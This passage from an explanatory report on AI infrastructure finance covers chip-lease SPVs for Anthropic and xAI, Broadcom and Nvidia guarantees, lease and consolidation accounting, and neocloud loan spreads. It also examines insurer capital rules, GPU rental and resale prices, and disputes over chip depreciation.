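The $35 billion is also a commitment that investors will fund over several years, not a sum that Anthropic's SPV received in June, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026). Financing is less settled for Broadcom's larger goal of more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. A Bank of America analyst estimated that reaching 20 gigawatts could require $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029, according to Reuters' *Private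 credit roundup* (2026). That is $18.5 billion a gigawatt, compared with $30 billion of senior notes for the first gigawatt or so. Part of the gap may be debt that rent will have repaid by 2029.

A second SPV for Anthropic followed on 26 October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says it will buy Broadcom's processors and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the collateral. Blackstone is the only provider of the committed part of the second-lien debt, which ranks behind the first-lien debt. The phrase "committed portion" suggests that some of the second-lien money had yet to be raised. Deliveries start in 2027, so the SPV presumably has little to pay for yet.

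This time Broadcom promised "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026), a Korean news report, puts that debt at about $43.5 billion, citing Reuters. Broadcom is supporting 69 percent of the $63 billion raised, compared with 87 percent of the notes in June. The unsupported amount has grown from $4.5 billion to $19.5 billion, though some of the $19.5 billion may be equity. This suggests that investors have become more willing to rely on Anthropic's rent and the chips alone.

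Broadcom's risk is harder to judge because the companies did not publish the conditions for payment. If the support applies whenever the SPV has to sell the chips, including after a default, it comes close to a guarantee of the first-lien debt. For example, if $43.5 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. If the support applies only when the lease ends, the lenders depend on Anthropic's rent until then, and by that time the rent may have repaid most of the debt. According to 황, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that Broadcom's financial risk could rise if it pursued several large deals of this kind in a short time.

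### xAI's vehicle

A smaller deal preceded the Anthropic deals. In January 2026, Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Valor's fund was spending $5.4 billion on computing equipment to lease for xAI's second data centre.

If the $3.5 billion is all debt, the lenders financed 65 percent of the purchase, compared with about 71 percent in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0. That leaves $1.9 billion for Valor's investors and others to supply. With that much equity, the equipment could lose about a third of its purchase price before a sale left the lenders short, even if they had not yet received any rent. In the June deal for Anthropic, the B notes provided a much thinner cushion of 13 percent beneath the senior notes, plus whatever equity the SPV raised, and the senior lenders relied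 on Broadcom's promise for the rest of their protection.

A chipmaker can support a lease by investing in the equity of a fund like Valor's, helping to pay for its own chips. It then loses money before the lenders do, but no more than it invested. It can instead guarantee the senior debt, as Broadcom did, in which case it may never pay anything, but its possible loss is much larger.

### Nvidia's $500 billion

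Nvidia has proposed leases on a larger scale than Broadcom, but much less of its plan is settled. In August 2026 it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up what it called independent compute financing platforms. The platforms aim to raise more than $500 billion of third-party capital "over time" (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia and partners aim to unlock $500bn in AI infrastructure spending*). AI labs, cloud companies and other businesses could use the money, but only for data centres built on Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia teams up with financial giants to create $500 billion AI infrastructure*.

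The companies signed memorandums of understanding, which record the parties' intentions and usually do not oblige anyone to lend, so the $500 billion is a target. As of early December, Nvidia and its partners do not appear to have announced a completed loan under the platforms. Broadcom's two deals are smaller, totaling $98 billion, but are backed by investors' commitments.

It is also unclear how much of the risk Nvidia bears. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the company has the option to backstop up to $125 billion, or 25 percent, of the potential deals, Reuters reported. Pinsent Masons instead says Nvidia has guaranteed that leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their original value throughout the lease. Under that guarantee, Nvidia would owe $130 million if the $1 billion of chips in the example fetched only $120 million. With an option, Nvidia could decline to back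 some deals, and the lenders to those SPVs would get nothing from it.

Huang's version is more credible because he speaks for the company that would pay, and because it fits better with agreements that are still memorandums. Pinsent Masons' description of Nvidia as absorbing the "first tranche" of losses is misleading even by the firm's own account. With a floor at 25 percent, Nvidia would pay nothing until the chips had lost three quarters of their value. By then, the SPV's owners and junior lenders may have lost all the money that rent had not yet repaid.

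According to 황, Nvidia's partners are meant to assess the chips' value independently, while Broadcom itself bears the risk that their value falls. Huang's option makes this contrast less sharp. A column from Breakingviews, Reuters' commentary service, argued that the platforms exist because Nvidia's customers cannot fund the equipment on their own balance sheets. That fairly describes many AI labs and neoclouds, but it also applies to most leases of expensive equipment, so it does not by itself show that these leases are unsound.

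### Whose balance sheet carries the debt?

*Building AI on credit*, a BIS bulletin (Eren, 2026), reports that companies are financing a rising share of AI investment through complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is off a company's balance sheet when consolidation rules allow the company not to report the SPV's assets and debts as its own. Separate lease rules determine whether the lab must report the rent it has promised to pay.

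US consolidation rules have a special test for a "variable interest entity", which usually means an SPV with too little equity to stand on its own or with owners who do not really control it. A company must consolidate such an SPV if it meets two conditions:

- it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's economic performance;
- it must absorb losses, or has a right to benefits, that could be significant to the SPV.

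International rules are similar: they require power, exposure to variable returns, and the ability to use the power to affect those returns.

Because a company has to meet both conditions, it can carry a very large risk and still leave the SPV out of its accounts if somebody else makes the important decisions. Once a lease SPV has bought the chips and fixed the rent, few decisions remain, mainly whether to sell the chips or lease them again after a default or when the lease ends. If the investors' manager makes those decisions, the lab that rents the chips and the chipmaker that guarantees them may both be able to leave the SPV out of their accounts. The lab has a weaker case for leaving the SPV out if it can buy the chips cheaply at the end of the lease, or if it both guarantees their value and controls their sale. CoreWeave owns and runs its SPVs, so it has to count their debts as its own.

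The investors might not consolidate the SPV either. Under US rules, an investment fund generally reports the companies it owns as investments at fair value and does not add their debts to its own. The SPV's debt can then be missing from the balance sheets of the lab, the chipmaker and the fund, and appear only in the SPV's own accounts, which outsiders rarely see.

US rules still generally require a guarantor to record a liability when it gives the guarantee, based on the guarantee's fair value, and to disclose the most it could have to pay. In the example of the $200 million guarantee, the chipmaker might record a liability of around $36 million and disclose the $200 million in a note. A guarantor may also have to consolidate the SPV later. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took control of the racks, Broadcom would have to reassess whether it controlled the SPV. It might then have to add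 the SPV's remaining debt to its own while the guarantee was also costing it money.

The lab's rent is harder to keep off its balance sheet. IFRS 16, the international standard, abolished the distinction between operating and finance leases for tenants, although Pinsent Masons tells companies to check which kind they have under it. The standard requires tenants to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet. US rules keep the distinction but require both kinds to go on the balance sheet. The tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the fixed rent it still owes. For the lab in the example, five annual payments of $175 million are worth about $699 million at an interest rate of 8 percent. Even if the lab leaves the SPV and its $900 million of debt off its balance sheet, it still reports most of the economic burden.

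An AI lab that leases chips records the lease as a liability only once the chips are available for use. Until then, it may have to disclose a large lease commitment in the notes to its financial statements. Anthropic would therefore begin recording liabilities for its leases under the $63 billion deal in 2027 at the earliest, as the equipment arrives.

A lab may never record a liability if it buys computing as a service. A contract counts as a lease only if the customer controls the use of particular equipment. If a neocloud chooses which machines to use and can freely replace them, the lab has a service contract, and its future payments stay off its balance sheet even if the contract is take-or-pay.

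## Why is this money cheap for companies with weak credit?

CoreWeave's own credit rating is B+, four steps below investment grade, according to S&P Global Ratings' *CoreWeave Inc. Assigned 'B+' Issuer Credit Rating, Outlook Stable* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $2.08 billion, made a loss before interest, and owed $536 million in interest. On the last day of that quarter, it closed an $8.5 billion loan at about 6 percent.

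### From 14 percent to 6 percent

CoreWeave's first large chip loan, DDTL 1.0 of August 2023, reportedly cost between 11 and 14 percent a year, according to Data Gravity. SOFR was then about 5.3 percent, so at 14 percent the spread was 8.7 percentage points. CoreWeave announced that its March 2026 loan, DDTL 4.0, has a floating-rate part at SOFR plus 2.25 points and a fixed-rate part at about 5.9 percent. SOFR averaged 3.65 percent in the 30 days to early April, according to FRED's *30-Day Average SOFR* (2026), so both parts cost about the same at the start. Measured from 14 percent, the rate fell by about 8 points, of which 1.65 came from lower SOFR and the rest from the narrower spread. On $8.5 billion, the narrower spread saves roughly $550 million a year.

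SOFR had since risen to 4.02 percent by 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026). A settlement of US Treasury debt helped push it above 4 percent at the end of November, as Cloud Y reported in *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025* (2026). The floating part of DDTL 4.0 now costs about 6.3 percent.

Fees and discounts add to these rates. CoreWeave's latest quarterly report gives an effective rate for each loan, which includes these costs spread over the loan's life. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) lists the effective rates as 15 percent for DDTL 1.0 and 7 percent for DDTL 4.0 in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. By this measure, the 2023 loan cost slightly more than the press reported, but the best rate has still fallen by more than half.

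The table also gives ratings from Moody's, whose grades run from Aaa down through Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B to C. The numbers 1 to 3 divide most grades into steps, called notches. Baa3 is the lowest investment-grade rating.

| Loan | Customers | Moody's rating | Spread over SOFR (points) | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave DDTL 1.0, August 2023 | Investment grade | – | About 6 to 9 | 15% |
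| CoreWeave DDTL 4.0, March 2026 | Meta | A3 | 2.25 | 7% |
| CoreWeave DDTL 5.0, May 2026 | Two below investment grade | Ba2 | 4.50 | 9% |
| Nebius, July 2026 | Microsoft | – | 2.50 | – |
| Lambda, August 2026 | One, investment grade | Baa2 | 3.00 | – |
| CoreWeave DDTL 5.5, August 2026 | Mixed, on three-year contracts | Ba2 | 5.50 | 11% |

Data Gravity reports that lenders still quote small neoclouds 8 to 9 percentage points over SOFR if they have no investment-grade customer. CoreWeave paid about the same spread in 2023.

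### The customer's credit

A lender's expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan it would then lose. If a borrower has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year and the lender would lose 40 percent of the loan, the lender needs a spread of 2 points to break even. At a 1 percent chance of default, it needs 0.4 points. A young company can't do much about its own credit record, but it can pledge a take-or-pay contract with a customer that has better credit, whom lenders call the offtaker. As long as the servers work, the offtaker's ability to pay matters more to the lender than the neocloud's.

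Two CoreWeave loans provide a fairly good test of this explanation. In *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, Friedman compared the March and May loans, which had the same lead banks and the same structure. The May loan, for customers with weaker credit, had a spread 2.25 percentage points wider, and Moody's rated it five notches lower. The loans closed seven weeks apart and went to somewhat different investors, so customer credit was not the only difference. But the May loan also had two customers instead of one and a full guarantee from CoreWeave, both of which should have made it cheaper.

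In August, Lambda was selling a loan to supply an investment-grade customer, which Dina identified as Nvidia in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (2026). Demand was strong enough for Lambda to cut the spread by 0.75 points. CoreWeave was selling DDTL 5.5 the same month. Its banks had first suggested a spread of 4.25 to 4.5 points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, but the loan ended up at 5.5 points and 97 cents, according to The Energy Mag. A general change in investors' mood would have moved both spreads in the same direction.

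Three neoclouds with investment-grade customers paid spreads between 2.25 and 3 percentage points on their 2026 loans. CoreWeave alone paid between 2.25 and 5.5 points, depending on the contracts behind the loan. The spread therefore varied more with the contracts than with the borrower.

Customer credit explains only part of the rate. DDTL 5.5 has the same ratings as DDTL 5.0 but costs a percentage point more, probably because its debt outlasts its contracts. An investment-grade company is not guaranteed the lowest rate either. In December, SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of chips from a company managed by Apollo, at a fixed rate of about 8.28 percent, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Lease payments may have to cover the owners' return as well as the lenders' interest, so the rate is not directly comparable with a senior loan's.

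The customer's credit cannot explain the fall in borrowing costs since 2023, because DDTL 1.0 also had an investment-grade customer. Its lenders had no precedent or repayment record to rely on, and most were investment funds, which tend to seek high returns. By 2026 the structure had a short repayment record and a credit rating, and banks and insurers were competing to lend. Customer credit explains most of the difference in borrowing costs among 2026 loans, but the fall over time probably owes more to the arrival of lenders who accept lower returns.

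### What the SPV adds

CoreWeave's SPVs let a lender rely on Meta's contract without also relying on everything else CoreWeave has signed. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 seven notches above CoreWeave itself, which was rated B1 according to tscsw in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, a critical note on CoreWeave's shares. CoreWeave receives whatever rent remains after the SPV has paid its bills and its lenders, so tscsw overstates the case in arguing that the loan contract leaves nothing for shareholders. But separating the best contracts does leave CoreWeave's other creditors with a weaker claim, so they charge higher interest. CoreWeave pays an effective 9 to 10 percent on its unsecured notes, which have no collateral.

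An SPV makes debt much cheaper when it holds a strong contract, but it seems to help little when the contract is weak. In 2026, CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 cost 9 and 11 percent, even though both have SPVs, collateral and a guarantee from CoreWeave. That is about the same as, or more than, the 9.25 percent on the unsecured notes CoreWeave sold in May 2025. Data Gravity concluded from the gap between those notes and CoreWeave's chip loans that the SPV structure alone is worth several percentage points, but the 2026 figures suggest otherwise.

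### Repayment, tranches and guarantees

Fast repayment protects lenders if the chips lose value. CoreWeave repays DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 over about four and a half years and depreciates its equipment over six. The DDTL 5.5 lenders advance 70 percent of the chips' cost, as the loan agreement defines it. If an SPV borrows $70 against $100 of equipment and repays it evenly over four and a half years, after two years it owes about $39 on equipment with a book value of about $67. The equipment could then sell for 40 percent less than its book value and still cover the loan.

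Splitting the debt into tranches shifts risk between lenders without changing the total. Suppose an SPV owes $900 million and has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, in which case its assets would bring in $600 million. The expected loss is $30 million, or 3.3 percent of the debt. If the SPV instead sells $600 million of senior debt and $300 million of junior debt, the senior lenders expect to lose nothing and the junior lenders expect to lose $30 million, or 10 percent of the junior debt. The split lowers the average interest rate only if some investors will accept an especially low rate on highly rated debt, as insurers often will.

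A guarantee can replace weak credit with strong credit, as Broadcom's backing did for most of the notes that financed Anthropic's chips. But its value depends on the guarantor's own credit. CoreWeave has fully guaranteed its most expensive loans but not its cheapest one, DDTL 4.0. The guaranteed loans cost more because lenders ask for CoreWeave's guarantee when its customers have weak credit, and a promise from a company rated B+ only partly makes up for that.

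### Why insurers want the debt

A life insurer collects money years before it has to pay it out. Suppose an insurer sells a saver an annuity that promises 5 percent a year for seven years. The insurer needs investments that pay more than 5 percent on a known schedule. A fixed-rate chip loan at 6.8 percent would leave it 1.8 percentage points for expenses, losses and profit. Because the saver usually pays a penalty for withdrawing early, the insurer can hold debt that would be hard to sell quickly. Pension funds also owe payments far in the future, though many fall due long after a chip loan has to be repaid.

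Several private equity firms own insurers or manage their money. Apollo has Athene, KKR has Global Atlantic, and Brookfield has its Wealth Solutions business. A firm's credit business finds or arranges loans, and the insurer buys some of them with premiums from its customers. The firm earns fees for managing the money and, if it owns the insurer, also keeps the profit left after paying policyholders. Blackstone mostly manages money for insurers it does not control. Its credit and insurance arm was the anchor investor in DDTL 4.0.

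A bond's credit rating largely determines how much capital, or money from the insurer's owners, an insurer must hold against it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for US state regulators, adopted the following capital charges for life insurers in 2021. The figures are before adjustments for tax and for how diversified the insurer's investments are.

| Moody's rating | Loan with that rating | Basic capital charge on $100 million |
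|---|---|---|
| A3 | CoreWeave DDTL 4.0 | $1.0 million |
| Baa1 | Lambda, October 2026 | $1.3 million |
| Baa2 | Lambda, August 2026 | $1.5 million |
| Ba2 | CoreWeave DDTL 5.0 and 5.5 | $4.5 million |

Suppose an insurer holds capital equal to twice the basic charge, and its owners want a 12 percent return on it. For $100 million of A3 debt, that return is about $240,000 a year, or a quarter of a percentage point of interest. For Ba2 debt, it is about 1.1 points. The difference of roughly 0.8 points is well under half of the 2.25-point gap between DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0. The capital rules therefore give borrowers a reason to seek an investment-grade rating, but most of the gap must come from higher expected losses and fewer potential buyers.

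The money is cheap only compared with what a neocloud would pay to borrow under its own name. Data Gravity estimates that the spread on DDTL 4.0 is about twice that of ordinary corporate debt with a single-A rating. Similarly, the SPV for Meta's Louisiana data centre sold bonds at 6.6 percent, about a point more than Meta's ordinary bonds paid, according to the technology publication The Information. Investors can earn more on this complicated new kind of debt than on a familiar bond with a similar rating.

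### Lambda's October loan

Lambda marketed its $1.008 billion loan of October 2026 to insurers and other investors in fixed-rate debt. The loan pays 6.78 percent a year in two instalments, according to *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Moody's rated it Baa1, and Morningstar DBRS rated it one notch higher, at A (low). The chips will serve two investment-grade customers in three deployments. Lambda can draw each part of the loan only when a cluster goes into service, so it has to fund construction with other money, and the lenders avoid the risk of delays.

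If Lambda draws the whole loan, a year's interest will be about $68 million. At 12.5 percent, roughly what a small neocloud with weaker customers would pay, it would be $126 million. Lambda's August loan, at SOFR plus 3 points, now costs about 7 percent before fees, slightly more than the October loan. That fits with the August loan's rating, which is one notch lower, though its floating interest rate may rise or fall.

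Rating agencies look at more than the customer's credit. KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026) lists the main considerations at that agency, which include:

- how durable the cash flow is and how the contracts are structured;
- power costs and whether the hardware will stay competitive;
- what the chips could earn from another customer or fetch in a sale;
- whether another company could take over as operator;
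- how much depends on one customer;
- whether there is enough cash for debt service, and whether the borrower will have to refinance.

Lambda's loan relies on customers with good credit and has no construction risk. Having two customers is less risky than having one, but two is still few. The risk from the operator is harder to judge, because Lambda has to keep the machines working.

A data-centre lease can be safer in this respect. When KBRA gave a BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a Michigan data centre, it noted that the tenant had few rights to end the lease or reduce the rent, and said it did not expect the leases to include any promises about service levels. It also cited a parent company's guarantee and said that repaying the notes did not depend on renewing the leases. Repaying DDTL 5.5 does depend on renewal.

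### What cheap debt does to the cost of computing

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips that will last five years and then be worthless. The owners supply a quarter of the money and want a return of 20 percent. If the debt costs 14 percent, the cost of capital is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 14 = 15.5 percent. The level yearly charge that repays the $1 billion and gives everyone their return is:

yearly charge = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

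where r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years. At 15.5 percent over five years, this comes to about $302 million. If each chip costs $50,000 with its share of the surrounding equipment, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips, and the charge per chip follows from dividing by the hours in a year.

| Interest on the debt | Cost of capital | Yearly charge | Charge per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
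| 14% | 15.5% | $302m | $1.72 |
| 11% | 13.3% | $286m | $1.63 |
| 6.5% | 9.9% | $263m | $1.50 |

Cutting the interest rate from 14 to 6.5 percent saves $39 million a year, or 22 cents per chip per hour. If electricity, space and staff cost another 57 cents, the full cost of running a chip for an hour falls from $2.29 to $2.07, about 10 percent. A neocloud that borrows at 6.5 percent can charge 13 cents an hour less than one that borrows at 11 percent and still earn the same return.

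The saving is proportionally smaller than the fall in interest rates because most of the yearly charge pays for the chips themselves. How long the chips earn money affects the charge more than the interest rate does. If the chips in the 6.5 percent case earned money for only four years, the charge would be $315 million a year, higher than with 14 percent debt over five years. The calculation ignores tax and assumes that the owners want a 20 percent return in every case. They may want more if the lenders charging low rates take the best contracts as security.

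### Is the price too low?

The main objection to these ratings and spreads is that they treat the loans as more independent than they are. Data Gravity argues that customers, neoclouds, lenders and chipmakers all depend on continued growth in demand for AI, so spreading the risk among them does not diversify it. An insurer that holds $2 million of capital against each $100 million A3 loan would lose $40 million if one loan defaulted and the insurer recovered 60 percent of its value. That loss equals the capital held against 20 such loans. These capital rules can work if defaults are rare and come at different times, but they offer much less protection if many AI companies fail together.

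Ratings also may not reflect differences that investors notice. DDTL 5.5 has the same ratings as DDTL 5.0, although its debt outlasts its contracts (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). Investors demanded another percentage point on DDTL 5.5, but an insurer's capital charge is the same for both. Chip loans are also too new to have a record through a long downturn. The Information notes that many data-centre borrowers sell private bonds, which require less disclosure than public ones, and sometimes borrow 90 to 95 percent of a project's cost.

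Lenders can reply that the spread already compensates them for considerable risk. If they lose 40 percent on each default, a spread of 2.25 points covers a 5.6 percent chance of default every year, which is very high for debt rated single-A. The SPVs also repay much of the debt while the chips are still fairly new. The extra point on DDTL 5.5 shows that investors were not relying only on the ratings.

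The reply is strongest for DDTL 4.0, because Meta could pay its rent from advertising revenue even if demand for AI collapsed. Lenders there worry more that CoreWeave, rated seven notches lower than Meta, might fail to keep the servers running and give Meta a reason to cancel. The objection is stronger for loans that depend on payments from AI labs that need new investment to pay their bills, and for DDTL 5.5 after its first contracts end. It also applies in part to Lambda's August loan. Nvidia is a very strong company today, but it earns most of its money from AI chips, so a fall in demand for AI would reduce both its income and the value of the lenders' collateral.

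## What are the chips worth if the borrower stops paying?

Three years into the earlier example, the $1 billion cluster has a book value of $500 million and secures $300 million of debt. But if the owner defaults, the lenders get whatever someone else will pay to rent or buy the chips.

### Four ways to measure an old chip

Arguments about how long AI chips last often mix up four quantities.

| Quantity | What it means | What lowers it |
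|---|---|---|
| Accounting life | The years over which the owner spreads the cost in its accounts | A new estimate by the owner |
| Physical life | How long the chip works | Heat, heavy use, failing memory, lack of repairs |
| Rental value | What a customer pays per hour | Better or more plentiful chips, slow networks, unreliable operators |
| Resale value | What a buyer pays for the hardware | Lower expected rents, running costs, the cost of moving it, other sellers |

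Chips can outlast both the loan and the useful life assumed in the accounts. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, and neoclouds were still renting it out in 2026. But a large cluster always has some broken chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) converts this to a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. For the 20,000 chips in the example, that would be about five failures a day. Meta counted interruptions, though, and a restart or repair may have fixed some of them, so the share of chips that die each year is probably lower.

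TradeIdea's blog post *The GPU Debt Trap* (2026) points out that a working chip can still be poor collateral, because its value also depends on energy efficiency, software and the newer chips on offer. Suppose a neocloud rents out a chip for $2.50 an hour and spends 57 cents of that on electricity, space and staff. If a new chip does four times as much work and rents for $6 an hour, a customer would pay at most $1.50 for the old one. At $1.50, the rent is 40 percent lower, but the cash left after running costs falls by 52 percent, from $1.93 to 93 cents. If the rent drops below 57 cents, the neocloud would do better to switch the chip off. If its site is short of power, it may remove the chip sooner, because a new one would earn more from the same electricity.

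A chip's resale value should fall faster than its rent, because a buyer is paying for the cash the chip will earn, and running costs take a growing share of the rent as it falls. The buyer also has to move the chip, test it and find a powered building for it.

### What the chips rent for

Most rentals are private contracts, so each price index depends on which companies answer a survey or which listings its compiler follows. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

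Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) gives earlier H100 figures from the data company Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* covers one-year H100 contracts, using a monthly survey of more than 100 neoclouds and other buyers and sellers. InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives prices for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation.

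| Chip | Measure | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | −23% |
| H100 | One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100 | Neocloud transactions | – | $2.74 (October 2026) | – |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | $5.52 (September 2026) | $6.62 (December 2026) | +20% |
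| B200 | Ornn index | $6.38 (September 2026) | $8.92 (December 2026) | +40% |

The two B200 indexes differ by about a third on the current price, a wide margin for anyone valuing collateral, but both show the price moving in the same direction.

Older chips have lost value more slowly than most people in the market predicted. Before late 2025, they generally expected H100 rents to drop steeply as Nvidia shipped Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply. Rents fell for much of 2025 and then rose, even as Blackwell deliveries grew. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis knew of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they signed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has an interest in this market. But Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, described the same turn in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. She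 said prices for all chips came down in 2025, and on-demand rents at neoclouds then rose 15 to 20 percent from January, even for the A100.

How fast the H100 has lost value depends heavily on the starting date. If the indexes are comparable, its rent fell about 5 percent a year between September 2024 and October 2026. The fall is about 33 percent a year if measured from the shortage price of $8 in early 2024.

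Shortages also contributed a lot to the recovery. Memory prices soared in early 2026 and server makers raised their prices by even more, so some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. Customers who couldn't get new chips rented old ones. For most of 2026, nearly all new capacity went into five-year contracts, which left few chips for shorter rentals and distorted their prices, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on SemiAnalysis' data.

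### The November fall

Contract rents for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's newest Blackwell products, fell 10 percent in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. In the same month, SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

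SemiAnalysis attributed the fall in contract rents to new supply rather than weaker demand, 华尔街见闻 reported. Nvidia is helping partners open more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for rentals of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts. New US export rules have also freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers were renting. The head of the neocloud General Compute estimated that the rules might return a gigawatt to the market, but did not expect that to cause an extreme glut, according to InternetUA.

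Some evidence supports a gloomier view. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers see AI start-ups quietly trying to offload rented computing, and its *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text in which labs sell their models' output, plunged. Greater use can make up for lower token prices for a while, but a lab can't keep paying more for computing if its revenue doesn't keep up.

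Prices for different contract lengths give a rough idea of how quickly the market expects rents to fall, which one month of bad data cannot establish. In July, Nishball and colleagues put the rent of a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4 on a six-year contract. Ignoring interest, those prices are consistent if one-year rents fall about 22 percent a year. A neocloud signing a new one-year contract in the chip's fourth year would then get about $3.25 an hour. That is 19 percent below the six-year price, and the cluster in the example could still pay its debts after a 20 percent fall. But the same calculation gives about $5.40 for a three-year contract, and $3.25 is 40 percent below that, so a lender that sized its loan on the three-year price would be in trouble.

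### What used chips sell for

Evidence on resale is much weaker. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for up to $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, more than the retail price of a new one, and that prices then dropped sharply. For the last quarter of 2026, CloudZero, which sells cloud cost-tracking software, lists new H100 cards at about $31,000 and used ones at $25,000 to $35,000. But it reports that a complete eight-chip server costs about 70 percent more new than used. If a new server costs $285,000, a used one is worth about $168,000, or $21,000 a chip.

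CloudZero compares the price of used servers with today's price for new ones, not with what their owners paid, and does not give the servers' age, so its figures do not show how fast the servers lost value. If a three-year-old server sold for 59 percent of its original price, it would have lost about 16 percent of its value a year, and the lenders in the example would be well covered.

Asking prices for the older A100 are weak evidence of what the chips would sell for. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports refurbished cards at about $7,800 and cites a Reddit commenter who had seen used ones sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that these are asking prices and indicative ranges, not a market-wide record of sales. None of them comes from a lender selling 20,000 chips at once.

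Professional investors also disagree about what the chips and the equipment around them are worth. Nvidia's plan for chip leases started a debate on Wall Street, and banks and investors seem to value the hardware below Nvidia's own estimate, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Aircraft appraisers can draw on a global registry, standard maintenance logs and a resale market dating to the 1970s. McNulty notes that lenders against AI chips have only a rental index launched in 2024 and a new derivatives exchange.

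### Burry's argument about depreciation

In November 2025, a month after one-year H100 rents reached their low, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest chip buyers of overstating their profits. Burry, known for predicting the 2008 US housing collapse, argued that they spread the cost of Nvidia hardware over too many years, given its product cycle of two to three years. According to Fortune (2025), he estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta. Across the industry, the effect would be roughly 20 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Just Exposed How Big Tech Is Inflating AI Profits* (2025).

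A company that buys $10 billion of chips records a cost of $1.67 billion a year if it depreciates them over six years, or $3.33 billion a year if it depreciates them over three. Using six years instead of three raises pre-tax profit by $1.67 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three, so the total cost does not change. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, the company using the six-year schedule still has them on its books at $5 billion and must write off that amount at once.

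The difference grows every year for a company that keeps increasing its chip purchases. If it buys $10 billion of chips in the first year and 70 percent more each year after that, depreciation in the third year is $9.3 billion with six-year lives and $18.6 billion with three-year lives.

In their 2025 filings, Alphabet and Oracle assumed that servers last six years, as CoreWeave does. Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five for some of its servers and networking equipment at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cut came ten months before Burry's post and supports his case for a shorter life, though not one as short as two or three years. In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers from five years to five and a half. Both companies had years of records from their own data centres, so their disagreement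 is a sign of how uncertain these estimates are.

Calling the practice fraud goes too far, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and any investor can redo the calculation. The more serious concern is that those lives may be wrong. The research firm Alpine Macro replied in December 2025 that fears about chip depreciation were overstated (Fortune, 2025). A product cycle measures how soon a better chip arrives. The old chip can keep earning money after that, as an airline can keep flying an old aircraft when a new model comes out. Labs can move older chips from training their largest models to less demanding work.

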